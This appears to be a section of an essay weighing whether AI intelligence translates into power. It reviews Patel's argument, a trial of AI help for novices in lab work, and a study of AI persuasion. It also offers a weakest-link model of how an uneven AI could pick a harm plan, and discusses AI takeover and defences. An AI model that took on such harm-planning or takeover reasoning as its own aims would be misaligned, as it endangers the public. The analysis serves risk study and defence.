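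The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, also separates intelligence from power. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many domains, he says, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it is skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. He thinks power comes mainly from the trust and authority that get large numbers of people to work with someone. Donald Trump, for example, is powerful because he has authority from a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate.

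The example of Stalin shows that success is a poor measure of ability when people start with different resources. Legg and Hutter's formula avoids this problem because his secret police would be part of the environment. To compare Stalin with other people, we would have to ask how well each would have done in his place.

The fact that the most powerful people aren't the cleverest is also weaker evidence than it looks that intelligence matters little for gaining power. Suppose power depended equally on ten unrelated traits, such as intelligence, ambition and luck. People whose power was four standard deviations above average, about one in 30,000, would then have an average IQ of about 119. Many physicists would score higher, even though intelligence mattered as much as any other trait. But the calculation doesn't show what would happen if a machine far exceeded the human range in one trait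 and lacked the others.

Patel adds that societies gain more from intelligence than clever individuals do. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him and built a global empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary capitalism, which he finds more likely than a single AI outthinking humanity.

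One reader replied that an AI might combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, and that thousands of copies could work together. Such a group would be closer to one of Patel's societies than to a lone genius. Bostrom had noticed that it might also avoid a problem human conspirators have. If 60 people out of 100 seize power, 35 of them could later turn on the other 25, so each has a reason to respect the existing rules. A single unified AI agent wouldn't have this problem. But copies of one model aren't automatically a unified agent, and copies with different assignments may end up working against each other.

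Patel's argument gives good reason to doubt that one mind would win by thinking harder than everyone else, but it doesn't show that the outcome would be safe. If automated firms outcompeted firms run by people, people could gradually lose control of the economy even if no AI outwitted them.

### Beginners in a laboratory

Two experiments published in 2026 measured how far AI systems' skills produce results outside a benchmark, and their findings differ. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners with physical laboratory work. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, where the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

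Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from mid-2025, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%).

So few people succeeded that the estimate of AI's effect is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

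Partial results slightly favored the group with AI. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with AI was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The models were weak at DNA assembly. They often suggested the wrong sequences and materials, and beginners couldn't easily tell. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most.

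Language models had already outperformed experts on written questions about such work. The trial therefore supports Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that test scores are a poor guide to practical usefulness. It is weaker evidence about the worst case. A trained biologist might have caught the models' mistakes, and Hong and colleagues note that newer biology software makes significantly fewer errors with genetic sequences. But a real attacker would have to set up a laboratory and obtain the materials, both of which the trial provided.

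### Debaters against chatbots

The other experiment tested persuasion, which is part of Bostrom's "social manipulation". *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change with the effect of a non-political chat.

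| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before their second attempt, 43 of them practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at each point in their earlier conversations. This didn't significantly improve their results.

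The AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the coached debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the debaters disappeared. The limit also reduced the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of humans and AI systems, the number of claims strongly predicted persuasiveness, and did so better than the number of accurate claims.

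This result bears on Aaronson and Davis's dispute about speed. At human speed the AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters, so its advantage seems to have come from how much it could write, not from better judgment about people. Extra speed can therefore be enough for a system to beat human experts once it has reached their level.

In the last study, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to the AI or to a professional canvasser. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. So the AI changed how much people gave as well as what they said they believed.

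The effects mostly faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. Neither AI nor human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. This fading would matter a lot to a party trying to change how a country votes, but much less to someone who only needs an employee to reveal a password today.

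Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The study doesn't refute this, because people often give to charity willingly, and agreeing with a policy requires no sacrifice. The participants were also paid volunteers, whereas outside a study an AI would first have to get its target's attention. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that platforms can restrict access by checking users' identities.

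The results of the two experiments are compatible. The chatbots did all the persuading themselves, in text, and only had to do better than a human rival. In the laboratory, the models could only advise people, who then had to recognize good advice and carry it out by hand. Success there also depended on whether the cells grew, regardless of how a rival performed.

### How much strength serious harm requires

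To do serious harm, an agent needs only enough strength in the capabilities its plan requires, given the opposition it faces. Bostrom makes a related argument using the "wise-singleton sustainability threshold". A set of abilities passes this threshold if a patient, well-coordinated agent that had them could eventually colonize much of the reachable universe. According to *Superintelligence 8*, the threshold appears to be low. Human intelligence would pass it, and so would some sets of skills that are strong in only a few narrow areas.

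However, Bostrom's definition assumes that the agent has no intelligent opponents. It shows that a narrow set of skills can be enough to acquire others, but it can't show that they would be enough to defeat people trying to stop the agent. Showing that would require thresholds that depend on the defenses.

An invented example shows how this works. Let c be the system's level in a capability, and t the level that a plan requires. The plan works only if c/t is at least 1 for every capability it needs, so its weakest link decides the outcome. But the system can choose the plan that suits it best. Its overall ability to do harm is therefore

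D = the highest value, over all plans, of the lowest c/t within the plan

and the system can succeed if D is at least 1.

| Capability | System's level | Level needed for plan A | Level needed for plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 9 | 8 | Not needed |
| Planning | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Persuasion | 8 | Not needed | 6 |
| Laboratory work | 2 | Not needed | 6 |
| Driving | 0 | Not needed | Not needed |

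Plan B fails because the system is bad at laboratory work. Plan A succeeds, with a lowest ratio of 9/8, and the system's inability to drive makes no difference. The system's average level is 5, but both plans would fail with a system that scored 5 in everything. An uneven system can thus be more dangerous than an even one with the same average, though people who hear that AI is "only" good at some things may expect the opposite.

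The example also shows something the threshold argument leaves out, which is that a plan usually needs more capabilities the more harm it is meant to do. Shutting down a hospital's computers may take little besides hacking. To keep control of the whole world, an AI would have to deal with governments that learn and respond, and keep power stations and chip factories running. It could rely on people to run them, but then it would have to keep those people alive. Or it could replace them with machines, which would require many more skills. The case for serious harm from an uneven system is therefore much stronger than the case for human extinction.

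### Weak links and separate safeguards

The critics' view of intelligence has a practical advantage. If dangerous capabilities are separate, defenders can look for the point at which each kind of plan is easiest to stop. In the example, better computer security could raise the hacking level plan A needs from 8 to 10, which would make it fail. This would not stop plan B if the system later became good at laboratory work. Restricting dangerous biological materials would help defend against plan B, but not against hacking.

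Narayanan and Kapoor prefer defenses of this kind. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say that their earlier essay recommended "resilience" for potentially catastrophic risks, and that resilience also matters for more diffuse ones. Resilience means preparing society to withstand and adapt to harm without having to predict exactly how AI will develop. Backups of a hospital's records, for example, are useful whether the attacker is a person or an AI.

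The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo illustrates both the value and the limits of weak links. It had plenty of money and several trained scientists, but practical difficulties defeated its attempts to use biological weapons in the early 1990s. The cult then switched to nerve gas, and in 1995 it killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway.

Defenders therefore have to block every workable plan, including plans they haven't thought of. This is a reason to have some safeguards that don't depend on a list of separate dangers. If several dangers come from the same AI model, its developer can reduce all of them by controlling who has access to it and what its agents may do without permission. Such controls can fail too, so defenders still need backups and checks on biological materials.

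A weak link also protects people only while it stays weak. An AI with money could hire someone who has the missing skill. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence without a body would probably need only "a single pair of helping human hands". The laboratory trial gives reason to doubt this, since more than 90% of the willing beginners with AI help failed after eight weeks. But an AI could hire an expert instead, and a better AI might explain each step more clearly. Hong and colleagues therefore argue that biosecurity policy should depend on repeated tests of people working with AI in real laboratories, rather than on a fixed judgment about current models.
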